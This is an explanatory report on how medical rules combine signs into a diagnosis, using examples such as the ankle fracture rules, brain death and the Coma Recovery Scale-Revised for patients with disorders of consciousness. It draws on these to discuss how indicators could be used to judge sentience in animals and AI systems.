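# How Medicine Combines Signs into a Diagnosis, and What This Offers for Judging Sentience

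## Signs, rules and errors in medical diagnosis

A diagnosis is a conclusion about which condition a patient has. Sometimes one image or blood test is enough, but often doctors have to combine several observations under a fixed rule, such as a minimum number of symptoms from a list or a minimum score. Professional bodies write these rules down so that two doctors who examine the same patient reach the same conclusion, and so that researchers in different hospitals study the same kind of patient. Some of the rules concern the mind, including one for deciding whether an unresponsive patient whose eyes are open is aware of anything, and others for diagnosing major depression and other mental disorders.

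People who ask whether an octopus or an AI system is sentient (able to feel anything at all) face a task similar to diagnosis, and they look to medicine for help. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, drew up a list of indicators that includes goal-directed behaviour. Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, later applied that list to patients with brain injuries. Doctors have long experience with people who cannot report what they feel, and researchers have published counts of medical mistakes. Nobody has such counts for AI systems. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, points out that nobody has independently established that any artificial system is conscious, so nobody can check whether about 70%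 of the systems given an estimated 70% chance of being conscious actually are. Koch counts brain-injured patients, infants and animals among the accessible cases on which researchers could validate indicators, but adds that success there would not show that the same indicators work in a machine.

### Signs, verdicts and two kinds of error

A sign is an observable feature, such as following a command or losing sleep, that counts towards a conclusion. Medical writers often use "sign" only for what an examiner observes and "symptom" for what the patient reports, but diagnostic rules count both in the same way, so this report calls both signs. The verdict is the overall conclusion reached by applying a rule to the signs.

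A diagnosis can miss a condition that is present or find one that is absent. In Brazil, de Carvalho, Marcolino and Daleffe (2025), in *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, reviewed the records of 144 patients aged 16 or younger who had an X-ray after an ankle sprain. Of the 29 patients whose X-ray showed a fracture, 24 were unable to walk four steps, which gives this sign a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a sign or rule detects) of 83%. Of the 115 without a fracture, 89 did not have the sign, which gives it a specificity (the share of non-cases that a sign or rule correctly leaves out) of 77%. The X-ray was the reference standard, meaning the best available way of settling who has the condition. Writers who consider a reference standard beyond doubt call it a "gold standard", as de Carvalho and colleagues do with the X-ray.

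Whether a verdict is right is one matter. Whether two examiners would reach the same verdict is another, and the word for that is reliability. Raw agreement exaggerates it. Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients, each calls 80 of them unaware and 20 aware, and they agree about 80 patients. Had both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, takes this into account:

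κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two doctors agree about four out of five patients, yet their kappa is only 0.375.

Doctors can also agree perfectly and all be wrong, for instance if they all mistake a reflex for a response to a command. A rule is valid if it captures what it should, and writers on measurement distinguish several kinds of validity. A rule has face validity if it looks sensible to people who know the subject. It has criterion validity if its results match an outside standard, either at the time, like the X-ray, or later, like the patient's recovery. Construct validity, which is looser and matters most where no outside standard exists, means that the results behave as a theory of the condition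 predicts. A measure of awareness, for example, should fall under general anaesthesia and rise again afterwards.

Face validity is the easiest of these to establish. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a probabilistic model for judging whether a system has the capacity for consciousness, and reports that the model passes face validity checks on a human and a thermostat. Passing these checks did not narrow the model's probabilities for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on which theories of consciousness the user favours and how the user reads the evidence.

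### Four ways to combine signs

Under an any-of rule, one listed sign is enough for a positive verdict. The Ottawa ankle rules, which date from 1992, work this way. They list five signs: pain when the examiner presses the bony knob on the outer side of the ankle, the knob on the inner side, or either of two points in the foot (each counts as a separate sign), and the inability to walk four steps. A patient with any of them gets an X-ray. In the Brazilian records, all 29 patients with a fracture had at least one sign, and so did 52 of the 115 without, so the rule had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 54.8%. With only 29 fractures, zero misses is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 88%, by an exact calculation. But de Carvalho and colleagues also cite a review of 27 studies and 15,581 patients that found the rules reliable for excluding fractures. False alarms do little harm,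 because each leads to a normal X-ray that corrects the verdict.

An all-of rule requires every listed sign. Doctors use one to determine death by neurological criteria, or brain death, in patients whose hearts still beat while a ventilator breathes for them. Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, which follow a 2023 consensus guideline, list eight items that the doctor must confirm. The coma must have a known and catastrophic cause. The doctor must rule out drugs, low body temperature and metabolic disturbances that could imitate brain death. The patient must not respond to sights, sounds or touch, and must have no cough or gag reflex, no reaction of the pupils or corneas, and none of the reflex eye movements that turning the head or putting ice water in the ear would normally produce. The patient must also take no breath during the apnoea test,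 in which the doctor disconnects the ventilator while carbon dioxide in the blood rises to at least 60 mm Hg and at least 20 above the patient's baseline. The last item, completing the examination, can be met in any of several ways, including a scan of blood flow in the brain if, for example, facial injuries prevent one of the reflex tests, so this all-of rule contains an any-of rule.

Doctors probably want every item here because a false positive would mean declaring a living patient dead. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* summarises the German procedure, which has the same core of coma, absent brainstem reflexes and apnoea, and adds a repeat examination or a further test to confirm that the loss is irreversible. Even with written rules, researchers keep finding differences in how doctors carry out the evaluation, which is partly why *Determination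 of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* (Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) condenses the 2023 guideline into a teaching aid.

A diagnosis of brain death requires every sign of absence, so a single breath or contracting pupil is enough to rule it out. When only two verdicts are possible, requiring every sign for one means that a single contrary sign establishes the other. If a patient must be judged either aware or unaware, a doctor who requires every sign of awareness to be absent before calling the patient unaware must call the patient aware when even one is present.

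A k-of-n rule lies between these extremes and requires any k or more signs from a list of n. Metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for diabetes and heart disease, is diagnosed this way. Merck Manuals' *Criteria Often Used for Diagnosis of Metabolic Syndrome* requires at least three of five signs: a large waist, high fasting glucose, high blood pressure, high triglycerides (a fat in the blood) and low HDL cholesterol. Sixteen different combinations satisfy this rule, and two patients who both satisfy it may have only one sign in common. Criteria like these, in which no single sign is required, are called polythetic, and psychiatry relies on them heavily. What counts as a sign is partly a matter of convention. The joint international version of the criteria, which *Biomarkers in Obesity-Related Metabolic Syndrome* applied to people in Slovakia, counts a patient on blood pressure drugs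 as having the blood pressure sign even if the drugs have brought the pressure down.

A weighted sum gives some signs more points than others and sets a minimum total. The criteria for lupus, an autoimmune disease that can attack almost any organ, changed from a k-of-n rule to a weighted sum. According to *New Criteria for Lupus* (Aringer, Leuchten and Johnson, 2020), the American criteria of 1982 required four signs out of eleven. The joint European and American criteria of 2019 first require a positive blood test for certain antibodies, and then give each sign between 2 and 10 points. Mouth ulcers score 2 points, seizures 5, joint involvement 6, and a severe form of kidney inflammation 10. A total of 10 points is enough to meet the criteria. Signs that tend to occur together are grouped into a domain, and only the highest-scoring sign in each domain counts, to avoid counting nearly the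 same thing twice. The 2019 criteria reached a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.4%.

Weighting the signs does not always improve accuracy much. *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus* compares the weighted criteria with an older set from 2012, which is largely a count of four signs, on the same Chinese patients. The older set had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 96.4%, while the weighted set had 95.3% and 97.8%. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

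Doctors sometimes keep two rules for one condition because each serves a different purpose. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* has a table with two rules for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The PERC rule is positive if a patient has any one of its listed signs, while the Wells score adds up points weighted by sign. A patient whose only listed sign is coughing blood is positive under PERC but has just 1 point on the Wells score, where anything up to 4 counts as low probability. These results don't contradict each other, because a negative PERC result lets a doctor stop testing, so the rule has to miss almost nobody with a clot, whereas the Wells score sorts patients by how probable a clot is.

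All four rules belong to one family. Let xᵢ be 1 if sign i is present and 0 if it is absent, and let wᵢ be its weight. The verdict is positive if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where t is the threshold. If every weight is 1, a threshold of 1 gives the any-of rule, a threshold of n gives the all-of rule, and anything between gives a k-of-n rule. An entry condition, like the antibody test for lupus, stands outside the sum.

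### The same five signs under different rules

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a condition has five signs, each with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, so that each sign appears in 60% of people with the condition and 10% of people without it. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group, meaning that the presence of one sign makes no other sign more or less likely. Real signs often violate this assumption, which affects how far one can add them up.

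The any-of rule misses a true case only if all five signs are absent, and correctly leaves out a non-case only if all five are absent:

- sensitivity = 1 − 0.4⁵ = 1 − 0.01024 ≈ 0.99
- specificity = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The all-of rule detects a true case only if all five signs are present, and wrongly includes a non-case only if all five are present:

- sensitivity = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08
- specificity = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

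For a rule of three out of five, one adds up the binomial probabilities of exactly three, exactly four and exactly five signs. There are ten ways to choose three signs out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to have them all:

- sensitivity = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 ≈ 0.68
- specificity = 1 − (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵) = 1 − 0.00856 ≈ 0.991

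The table gives all five thresholds, with the errors to expect among 1,000 people of whom half have the condition.

| Signs required | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, out of 500 with the condition | Wrongly included, out of 500 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 0.99 | 0.59 | 5 | 205 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 44 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.991 | 159 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.9995 | 332 | fewer than 1 |
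| 5 (all-of) | 0.08 | 0.99999 | 461 | fewer than 1 |

The signs, the patients and the care taken by the examiners are the same in every row, yet the number of missed cases ranges from 5 to 461 depending on how many signs the rule requires. Whoever picks that threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many misses to accept for each false alarm. Facts about the signs are not enough to settle that choice. Even someone who only wants the fewest total errors has to know how common the condition is. If half the people have it, requiring two signs gives the fewest errors, about 84 in 1,000. If only one in ten has it, requiring three signs is better than requiring two, with about 39 errors in 1,000 instead of about 82.

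The example also shows that an any-of rule can give a positive diagnosis when the findings as a whole make the condition less likely. A likelihood ratio compares how often a finding occurs in people with a condition and in people without it, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after the examination. In the example, a sign that is present has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and a sign that is absent has one of 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44. For a person with one sign present and four absent, the combined ratio is 6 × 0.44⁴, or about 0.23, so that person is less likely to have the condition than before the examination, but still counts as positive under the rule. Only a strong fear of missing cases could justify using the rule with signs like these. If each sign almost never occurred without the condition, with a specificity of 0.999, the same pattern would multiply the odds by about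 15, and the rule would have an overall specificity of 0.995.

The absence of a sign is therefore evidence, but its strength depends on the patient. Farisco and colleagues prefer "indicator" to "criterion" because a missing indicator does not prove that consciousness is missing. This is logically correct, but in the example each absent sign still cuts the odds by more than half. A paralysed patient, however, cannot follow a command to move, whether aware or not. In such patients, following commands has a sensitivity near zero and a likelihood ratio when absent close to 1, so its absence should barely change the odds of consciousness.

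Real patients show the same trade-off as the invented ones. Of the 29 young people with fractures in the Brazilian records, 5 had exactly one Ottawa sign, 22 had two and 2 had three. If doctors had required two signs before ordering an X-ray, they would have found 24 of the 29 fractures (83%) instead of all of them, and if they had required three, they would have found 2. Among the 115 patients without a fracture, 52 had at least one sign. Those 52 had 68 signs in total, so at most 16 of them could have had two or more, and requiring two signs would have raised the specificity from 55% to at least 86%.

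### Coma and the states that follow it

The medical rules most relevant to sentience concern patients with severe brain injuries. *Comprehensive systematic review update summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018), a review for an American clinical guideline, defines consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings. It separates arousal, or wakefulness, from awareness of some content, such as a sensation or a thought. Arousal depends on the brainstem and awareness on the cortex. An injury can damage one more than the other, so a patient can be awake without being aware.

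*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (Ahmad, 2026) describes coma as the absence of both wakefulness and awareness. The patient's eyes stay shut, and nothing wakes the patient. Unlike a brain-dead patient, a comatose patient may keep brainstem reflexes and breathe unaided. Good recoveries from a short coma are not unusual.

A patient is in a vegetative state if their eyes open again and they have cycles of sleep and waking, but they show no behavioural sign of awareness. Many European doctors prefer to call this condition unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Because the definition is based only on behaviour, a patient who meets it may still be aware but unable to show it. Researchers have found some patients whose brain activity responds to commands even though they don't move at all.

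Until 2002 doctors had no agreed name for patients who were in neither a coma nor a vegetative state but responded only now and then. *The minimally conscious state* (Giacino, Ashwal and colleagues, 2002) gave consensus criteria for diagnosing this group as being in a minimally conscious state, in which patients show "inconsistent but discernible evidence of consciousness". Such a patient may follow a moving object with their eyes in the morning but not in the afternoon. The behaviour has to be reproducible, so that one coincidence does not count, but it need not be constant. Patients emerge from the minimally conscious state when they can communicate functionally or use everyday objects for their intended purpose.

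Decisions about pain relief and about withdrawing life support may depend on whether a patient is diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, note that minimally conscious patients have better prospects of recovery than vegetative patients. They also note that painful stimulation activates much the same brain networks in minimally conscious patients as in healthy people, which suggests that these patients can feel pain.

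Doctors have no test that shows awareness directly. The reference standard that researchers have used most is the consensus of the team that looks after the patient, and the 2018 review by Giacino and colleagues puts its error rate at 30% to 40%. That figure comes from treating a more systematic bedside examination as more accurate. Schnakers and colleagues made this comparison in 103 Belgian patients with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard examination of hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The teams had unanimously called 44 of the patients vegetative, but the scale showed signs of awareness in 18 of them. Those 18 results are the teams' errors if the scale is the reference standard, but false positives if the consensus is, which would give the scale a specificity of only 59% in this comparison. Schnakers and colleagues think the teams were mistaken, because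 the scale requires a response to recur before the examiner may score it. They concede that their examiners knew each team's diagnosis beforehand, and that they cannot exclude false positives on the scale.

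## The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and the rule that one sign is enough

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), which Schnakers and colleagues used to check the Belgian teams' diagnoses, is now the standard bedside examination for patients with disorders of consciousness. Giacino, Kalmar and Whyte first tested it on 80 patients in an American rehabilitation hospital, in *The JFK Coma Recovery Scale-Revised* (2004). *From detection to decision*, a paper from September 2026, still describes it as the clinical reference standard. One examination usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to the developers' FAQ, *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020).

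### Six subscales and 23 items

The CRS-R has 23 items in six subscales. Each subscale runs from reflexes at the bottom to behaviour that needs thought at the top. The examiner starts near the top and works down until the patient passes an item, and the number of that item is the patient's score on the subscale.

| Subscale | Items that do not count as signs of awareness | Items that suffice for "minimally conscious" | Items that suffice for "emerged" |
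|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory (0–4) | 1 startle, 2 turning towards a sound | 3 reproducible and 4 consistent movement to command | |
| Visual (0–5) | 1 blinking at a threat | 2 fixation, 3 pursuit, 4 reaching for an object, 5 recognising an object | |
| Motor (0–6) | 1 abnormal posturing, 2 pulling a limb away | 3 localising pain, 4 handling an object, 5 automatic movements | 6 using objects for their purpose |
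| Mouth and speech (0–3) | 1 oral reflexes, 2 sounds or mouth movements | 3 intelligible words | |
| Communication (0–2) | | 1 intentional | 2 functional |
| Arousal (0–3) | 1 eyes open when stimulated, 2 eyes open unaided, 3 attention | | |

Eleven of the 23 items are signs of the minimally conscious state and two are signs that the patient has emerged from it. Doctors call the minimally conscious state "plus" if the patient shows some sign of language, such as following a command, recognising a named object or saying a word, and "minus" if the only signs are actions such as following a mirror or reaching for a ball.

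The line between the items that count and those that don't is less obvious than it may seem from the table. Turning the head towards a voice does not count, but moving a hand to a painful spot does. Examiners can score the second item for mouth and speech when a patient makes a movement that looks like an attempt to speak and that no reflex explains, but a patient who does only this is still vegetative under the rule. Examiners also ask the family about smiles, tears or gestures in response to something specific, such as a family photograph, and record them as a supplementary item that doesn't add to the score.

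### How an examiner tests for a sign

To test whether a patient follows commands, the examiner first watches for one minute and notes the patient's spontaneous movements. *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) tells the examiner to choose commands the patient is physically able to carry out and to avoid movements the patient often makes spontaneously. At least one command must involve objects. The examiner might hold up a cup and a comb about 40 cm apart, ask the patient to look at the cup, swap the objects and ask again, then do the same with the comb. Another command, such as "open your mouth", must not involve objects and is given four times at 15-second intervals. A response counts only if it is clear, correct and begins within 10 seconds. Three correct responses out of four on any one command earn 3 points, for reproducible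 movement to command. Four out of four on two different commands earn 4 points.

Each sign therefore has its own k-of-n rule, and we can calculate the chance of getting three out of four by coincidence. Suppose a patient who understands nothing happens to open their mouth in one 10-second window out of ten. The probability of at least three apparent responses in four trials is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or about 0.4%. If the patient opens their mouth in half of all windows, the probability is 5/16, or 31%, which is why the minute of watching matters. It is also 31% for a patient whose eyes land at random on one of the two objects in every trial, though probably few vegetative patients shift their gaze that clearly each time. A patient who always looks left does not pass, because the examiner swaps the objects and the patient gets only two trials right.

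For visual pursuit, the examiner holds a mirror 10 to 15 cm from the patient's face and tilts it slowly up, down, left and right, twice in each direction. The patient passes if their eyes twice follow the mirror through 45 degrees without losing it. If the patient fails, the examiner may cover one eye and try again. *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which a moving mirror worked better than a moving person or object. Fixation is easier. The examiner moves a bright object quickly to four places in the visual field, and at least twice the patient's eyes have to find it and stay on it for more than two seconds.

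To test whether a patient localises pain, the examiner squeezes a finger or toe for at least five seconds, twice on each side of the body. Pulling the limb away scores 2 points and counts as a reflex. The patient scores 3 points, enough for a diagnosis of "minimally conscious", if another limb touches the painful spot or the examiner's hand in at least two of the four trials.

A patient can show one of the signs, "automatic motor response", without following instructions. The examiner normally scores it after seeing two spontaneous actions, such as scratching the nose or grabbing a tube. If there are none, the examiner waves and says "show me how to wave", then waves again and tells the patient to hold still, and repeats both steps. The patient passes by waving both times after being told to hold still, whatever happened in the other two trials. The wave counts because waving back is a familiar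 social habit.

The two signs of emergence are stricter. For functional communication, the patient has to answer six questions correctly, such as "Am I clapping my hands right now?" Someone who guessed would do this once in 64 attempts on average. For functional object use, the patient has to show how to use two objects, such as a comb and a cup, correctly in all four trials.

Examiners should not score a response they are unsure about. As a rule of thumb, *Coma Recovery Scale* suggests that an examiner should believe at least nine out of ten observers would agree. If a patient cannot attempt an item, for instance because of blindness or a broken arm, the examiner leaves it blank instead of entering a zero and adds a code for the reason. A blank does not prevent a positive verdict, since any other sign is enough. But it leaves a negative verdict incomplete, because one of the conditions for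 calling the patient vegetative has not been checked.

### From the 2002 definition to the rule

The list of signs comes from the 2002 consensus definition by Giacino and colleagues. Giacino then led the revision of the scale so that its items would match the definition. The developers say that the scale is highly sensitive to signs of consciousness because it contains the 2002 criteria. That is a good reason to expect it to detect the behaviour the experts listed, but a scale built from their list cannot be used to test whether they listed the right behaviour.

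The definition needs only one sign. *Prognostic value of auditory evoked potentials in disorders of consciousness*, a review from 2026, puts it as at least one reproducible sign of volition, such as following a simple command, saying an intelligible word or steadily following something with the eyes. Schnakers and colleagues turned this into conditions on the subscale scores:

- Vegetative: auditory ≤ 2 AND visual ≤ 1 AND motor ≤ 2 AND mouth and speech ≤ 2 AND communication = 0 AND arousal ≤ 2
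- Minimally conscious: auditory 3–4 OR visual 2–5 OR motor 3–5 OR mouth and speech = 3 OR communication = 1
- Emerged: motor = 6 OR communication = 2

The examiner has to check for emergence first, because a patient who can answer questions will usually satisfy the second line too. For the remaining patients, "vegetative" is an all-of rule that requires every sign to be absent, and "minimally conscious" is an any-of rule that requires at least one to be present. Together they cover everyone except a patient with 3 points for attention and no other sign. But to earn those points, a patient may miss no more than three of the examiner's prompts in the whole examination, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without following a command.

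### Why the total score gives a different answer

Adding up the six subscale scores gives a total between 0 and 23. The developers intend it mainly for following a patient's recovery over time and advise against relying on it for diagnosis. Two invented patients show why:

| Subscale | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 2 (turns towards sounds) | 0 |
| Visual | 1 (blinks at a threat) | 2 (fixation) |
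| Motor | 2 (pulls limbs away) | 0 |
| Mouth and speech | 2 (makes sounds) | 0 |
| Communication | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal | 2 (eyes open unaided) | 1 (eyes open when touched) |
| Total | 9 | 3 |
| Verdict | Vegetative | Minimally conscious |

Patient A has three times as many points but the worse diagnosis. The total is a weighted sum, but the weights come from the number of steps on each subscale, not from what each step indicates about awareness. Intentional communication scores 1 point and is enough for a diagnosis of minimal consciousness, while turning towards a sound scores 2 and does not affect the diagnosis. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* (Boltzmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a study of 327 patients in a German rehabilitation clinic, rejects the total as a diagnostic indicator for this reason. It gives scores of 7 to 9 as an example of a range that contains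 both vegetative and minimally conscious patients. In principle, the overlap extends down to a score of 3.

In *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Total Score*, Bodien, Carlowicz and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 252 patients, on average 48 days after injury. They tested how well several cut-offs for the total score separated patients who were minimally conscious, or had emerged from that state, from those who were vegetative or comatose.

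| Total needed for "aware" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 94% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 11 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 80% |

They recommend a cut-off of 10 for researchers who want only aware patients in a trial, and 8 for doctors who want to avoid both kinds of error. If all six subscale scores are available, they advise using those instead.

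The reference standard in this study was the diagnosis from the same CRS-R examination, so sensitivity and specificity measure only how closely two ways of combining the same six numbers agree. The perfect specificity at 10 follows almost entirely from the scoring table. A vegetative patient can score at most 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 9, so none can reach 10 in any sample. The sensitivity of 0.78 does show that more than a fifth of the patients with a sign of awareness had totals below 10, but it depends on the sample and would be lower in a hospital with more patients like patient B. A total of 10 is good evidence that a patient showed at least one of the listed signs, which helps when reading an old study that reports only totals, but it adds no evidence that patients with those signs are aware.

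The total score is no better at identifying patients who have emerged. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months*, followed 227 patients in China, of whom 118 emerged within six months, as judged by functional communication or object use. Of these, 37 scored between 16 and 22 out of 23, so requiring a perfect score would have missed nearly a third of the patients who emerged.

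### How often one sign decides, and how well examiners agree on it

The rule that one sign is enough matters most for patients who show only one. Wannez, Gosseries and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of coma-recovery scale-revised signs of consciousness*, reviewed ten years of records in Liège and found 282 minimally conscious patients whose examiners had tested every sign. The examiner saw only one sign in 115 of them (41%), all of whom would have counted as vegetative if the rule had required two. The single sign was reproducible movement to command in 35% of the 115, fixation in 27% and pursuit in 20%. Dropping fixation from the list would have changed the diagnosis of about 31 people.

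Of the 18 patients whom Schnakers and colleagues moved from vegetative to minimally conscious, 14 met only one criterion: eye movements in eight, following a command in four, localising pain in one and automatic movements in one. The other four met several. Clinical teams had disagreed about another 18 patients, and 16 of these showed signs of awareness on the scale, again most often eye movements. Schnakers and colleagues also report that the teams missed awareness significantly more often in long-standing cases (14 of 29) than in recent ones (4 of 15), with a chi-squared value of 7. An ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives about 1.9, so chance could easily produce this difference.

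Eye movements are also where examiners have had trouble agreeing. Giacino and Kalmar (2006), in *CRS-R Properties*, summarise the reliability tests from the 2004 study, in which two examiners saw the same 20 patients on the same day. Their total scores correlated closely. Their diagnoses matched in 16 of the 20 cases (kappa 0.60), and in two of the other four they disagreed about whether the patient was vegetative or minimally conscious. The two examiners' scores on the visual subscale differed systematically, and Giacino and Kalmar found no procedural mistake that explained it. Diagnoses agreed better when the same examiner repeated the assessment within about a day and a half (kappa 0.82).

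It makes sense that the totals agreed better than the diagnoses, because if one examiner sees the eyes settle on an object and the other does not, the totals differ by only one point out of 23, but the diagnosis can change from vegetative to minimally conscious. Twenty patients are too few to estimate kappa precisely, and some later validations of translated versions reported much higher agreement. Russo, Sampayo and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness*, cite 0.92 for the Japanese version and 0.99 for the Russian one. Examiners' experience probably helps too, since the developers mention preliminary evidence that it affects reliability.

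The any-of rule also affects comparisons between the CRS-R and other methods. The 2004 study compared it with the Disability Rating Scale, an older and more general measure, and the two scales agreed in 70 of 80 patients. The other ten were minimally conscious according to the CRS-R but not according to the older scale. All ten had visual pursuit, which the older scale does not include. When one sign is enough, the method with the longer list of signs will tend to classify more patients as aware, even if some of the extra signs are worthless.

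That weakens the defence that Schnakers and colleagues offered for their 18 new diagnoses. They argued that when the existing standard is poor, apparent false positives may only show that the new test is more sensitive. This is logically correct, but the same argument could defend a test that mistook reflexes for awareness. Their better argument is that the scale requires repeated responses, which rules out most coincidences but not a reflex that recurs. Repetition also doesn't fully make up for the examiners' knowledge of the teams' diagnoses, since an examiner who expects to find missed awareness only has to be generous about one sign out of eleven. Brain-based tests and the patients' later recovery can provide evidence from outside the scale.

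In Hangzhou, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 137 patients, 89 of whom doctors had called vegetative. One CRS-R examination changed 22 of these 89 diagnoses (25%) to minimally conscious and showed that one more patient had emerged from the minimally conscious state. The 25% is well below the 41% in Belgium, which Wang and colleagues think may be because doctors have come to understand these conditions better. Doctors had called another patient minimally conscious, but the examiners found no sign of consciousness in the first examination or any later one.

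### What repeated examinations add

Minimally conscious patients respond inconsistently by definition, so a single examination may miss their signs of consciousness. Wang and colleagues found signs of minimal consciousness in 22 of the 89 patients thought to be vegetative after one examination, and in 34 after at least five examinations within a week. Repetition may not account for all of the increase, because they also asked relatives what interested each patient and used personal items as stimuli.

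Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), in *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, examined 123 patients in Liège at least six times within ten days. All had been in their condition for months or years, so little spontaneous recovery was likely in that time. After each examination, a patient kept the highest diagnosis received so far, and the highest from all six served as the reference standard. Fifty-eight patients also had a seventh examination.

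| Examinations so far | Diagnosis still below the best of six (123 patients) | Diagnosis still below the best of seven (58 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% |
| 2 | 24% | 34% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 4 | 9% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | none, by definition | 3% |

Of the 62 patients who seemed vegetative at first, 22 later showed a sign of awareness, and 16 of those followed a command. The sixth examination alone missed awareness at about the same rate as the first (37% against 36%), and shuffling the order of the examinations made no difference, so the patients were fluctuating rather than improving. Wannez and colleagues recommend at least five examinations within a short period, such as two weeks, and *Coma Recovery Scale* also says that up to five may be needed.

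When the reference standard is the highest result from six examinations, a diagnosis after two can be lower than the standard but never higher, so every disagreement counts as missed awareness and none as a false alarm. Wannez and colleagues saw this problem and repeated the analysis with the 100 patients whose best diagnosis had appeared at least twice. The effect remained, and they concluded that false positives could not explain it. But 40 of the 123 patients were vegetative in all six examinations, so they were among the 100 automatically. Of the 83 patients with a higher final diagnosis, 23 (more than a quarter) reached it only once, though for some of these the single result may have decided between "minus" and "plus" rather than whether the patient was aware at all.

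Wannez and colleagues diagnosed minimal consciousness from a single appearance of a sign, but they required the same kind of behaviour in two consecutive examinations to diagnose emergence from that state. Six patients showed such behaviour once but not in the next examination, so they kept the diagnosis of minimally conscious.

If a patient shows a sign with probability p in each examination, and the examinations are independent, the probability of at least one positive result in m examinations is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The same formula applies to false positives. The table compares the usual rule, which requires one positive examination, with a rule that requires two. It assumes that an aware patient shows a sign in 80% of examinations and that an examiner wrongly scores a sign in 5% of examinations of an unaware patient.

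| Examinations | Aware, at least one positive | Unaware, at least one positive | Aware, at least two positive | Unaware, at least two positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 64% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 23% | 99% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 40% | over 99.99% | 9% |

Under the usual rule, nearly all of the benefit comes in the first three examinations, but false positives keep accumulating after that. Requiring two positive results out of five would remove most of the false positives and miss almost none of the patients who respond 80% of the time, but it would miss many more of those who rarely respond. Someone who shows a sign in 20% of examinations has a 67% chance of at least one positive result in five, but only a 26% chance of at least two.

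The size of the problem depends on the true rate of false positives, and a study from Hangzhou offers some evidence about that rate. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Minimal Number of Repeated Examinations for Random Responsiveness*, examined 100 patients in up to 13 rounds over at most 20 days. Patients left the study as soon as they showed a sign of awareness. Two examiners scored each patient independently and settled disagreements with a third person and a video recording. They identified 59, 6, 5 and 3 patients in the first four rounds, 73 in all, and none in the remaining nine.

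Yang and colleagues wanted to know how many rounds of examination are enough. If every minimally conscious patient has the same probability of responding in each round, the number of new cases should shrink by a constant factor from round to round, and the probability can be calculated from that factor. They arrived at about 81% for patients with traumatic injuries and 85% for the others. To bring the chance of missing such a patient below one in 10,000, they calculated that doctors need six examinations for the first group and five for the second. However, the assumption of equal probabilities looks doubtful. With 38 traumatic cases and a probability of 81%, doctors should have found about one new patient in the third and fourth rounds together, but they found five. Some patients probably respond much less often than others, and five or six examinations would miss them more often than the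 calculation suggests.

The model also assumes that an unaware patient never produces a positive result, and the data give this some support. Twenty-seven patients went through all nine of the later rounds without a positive result, a total of 243 examinations. If examiners had wrongly scored a sign 5% of the time, about 12 of those examinations would have been positive. Zero out of 243 is compatible with an error rate of at most about 1.2%, at which roughly 6% of unaware patients would be wrongly scored positive at least once in five examinations. The 5% rate in the table is therefore probably too high for examiners who work in pairs with a camera.

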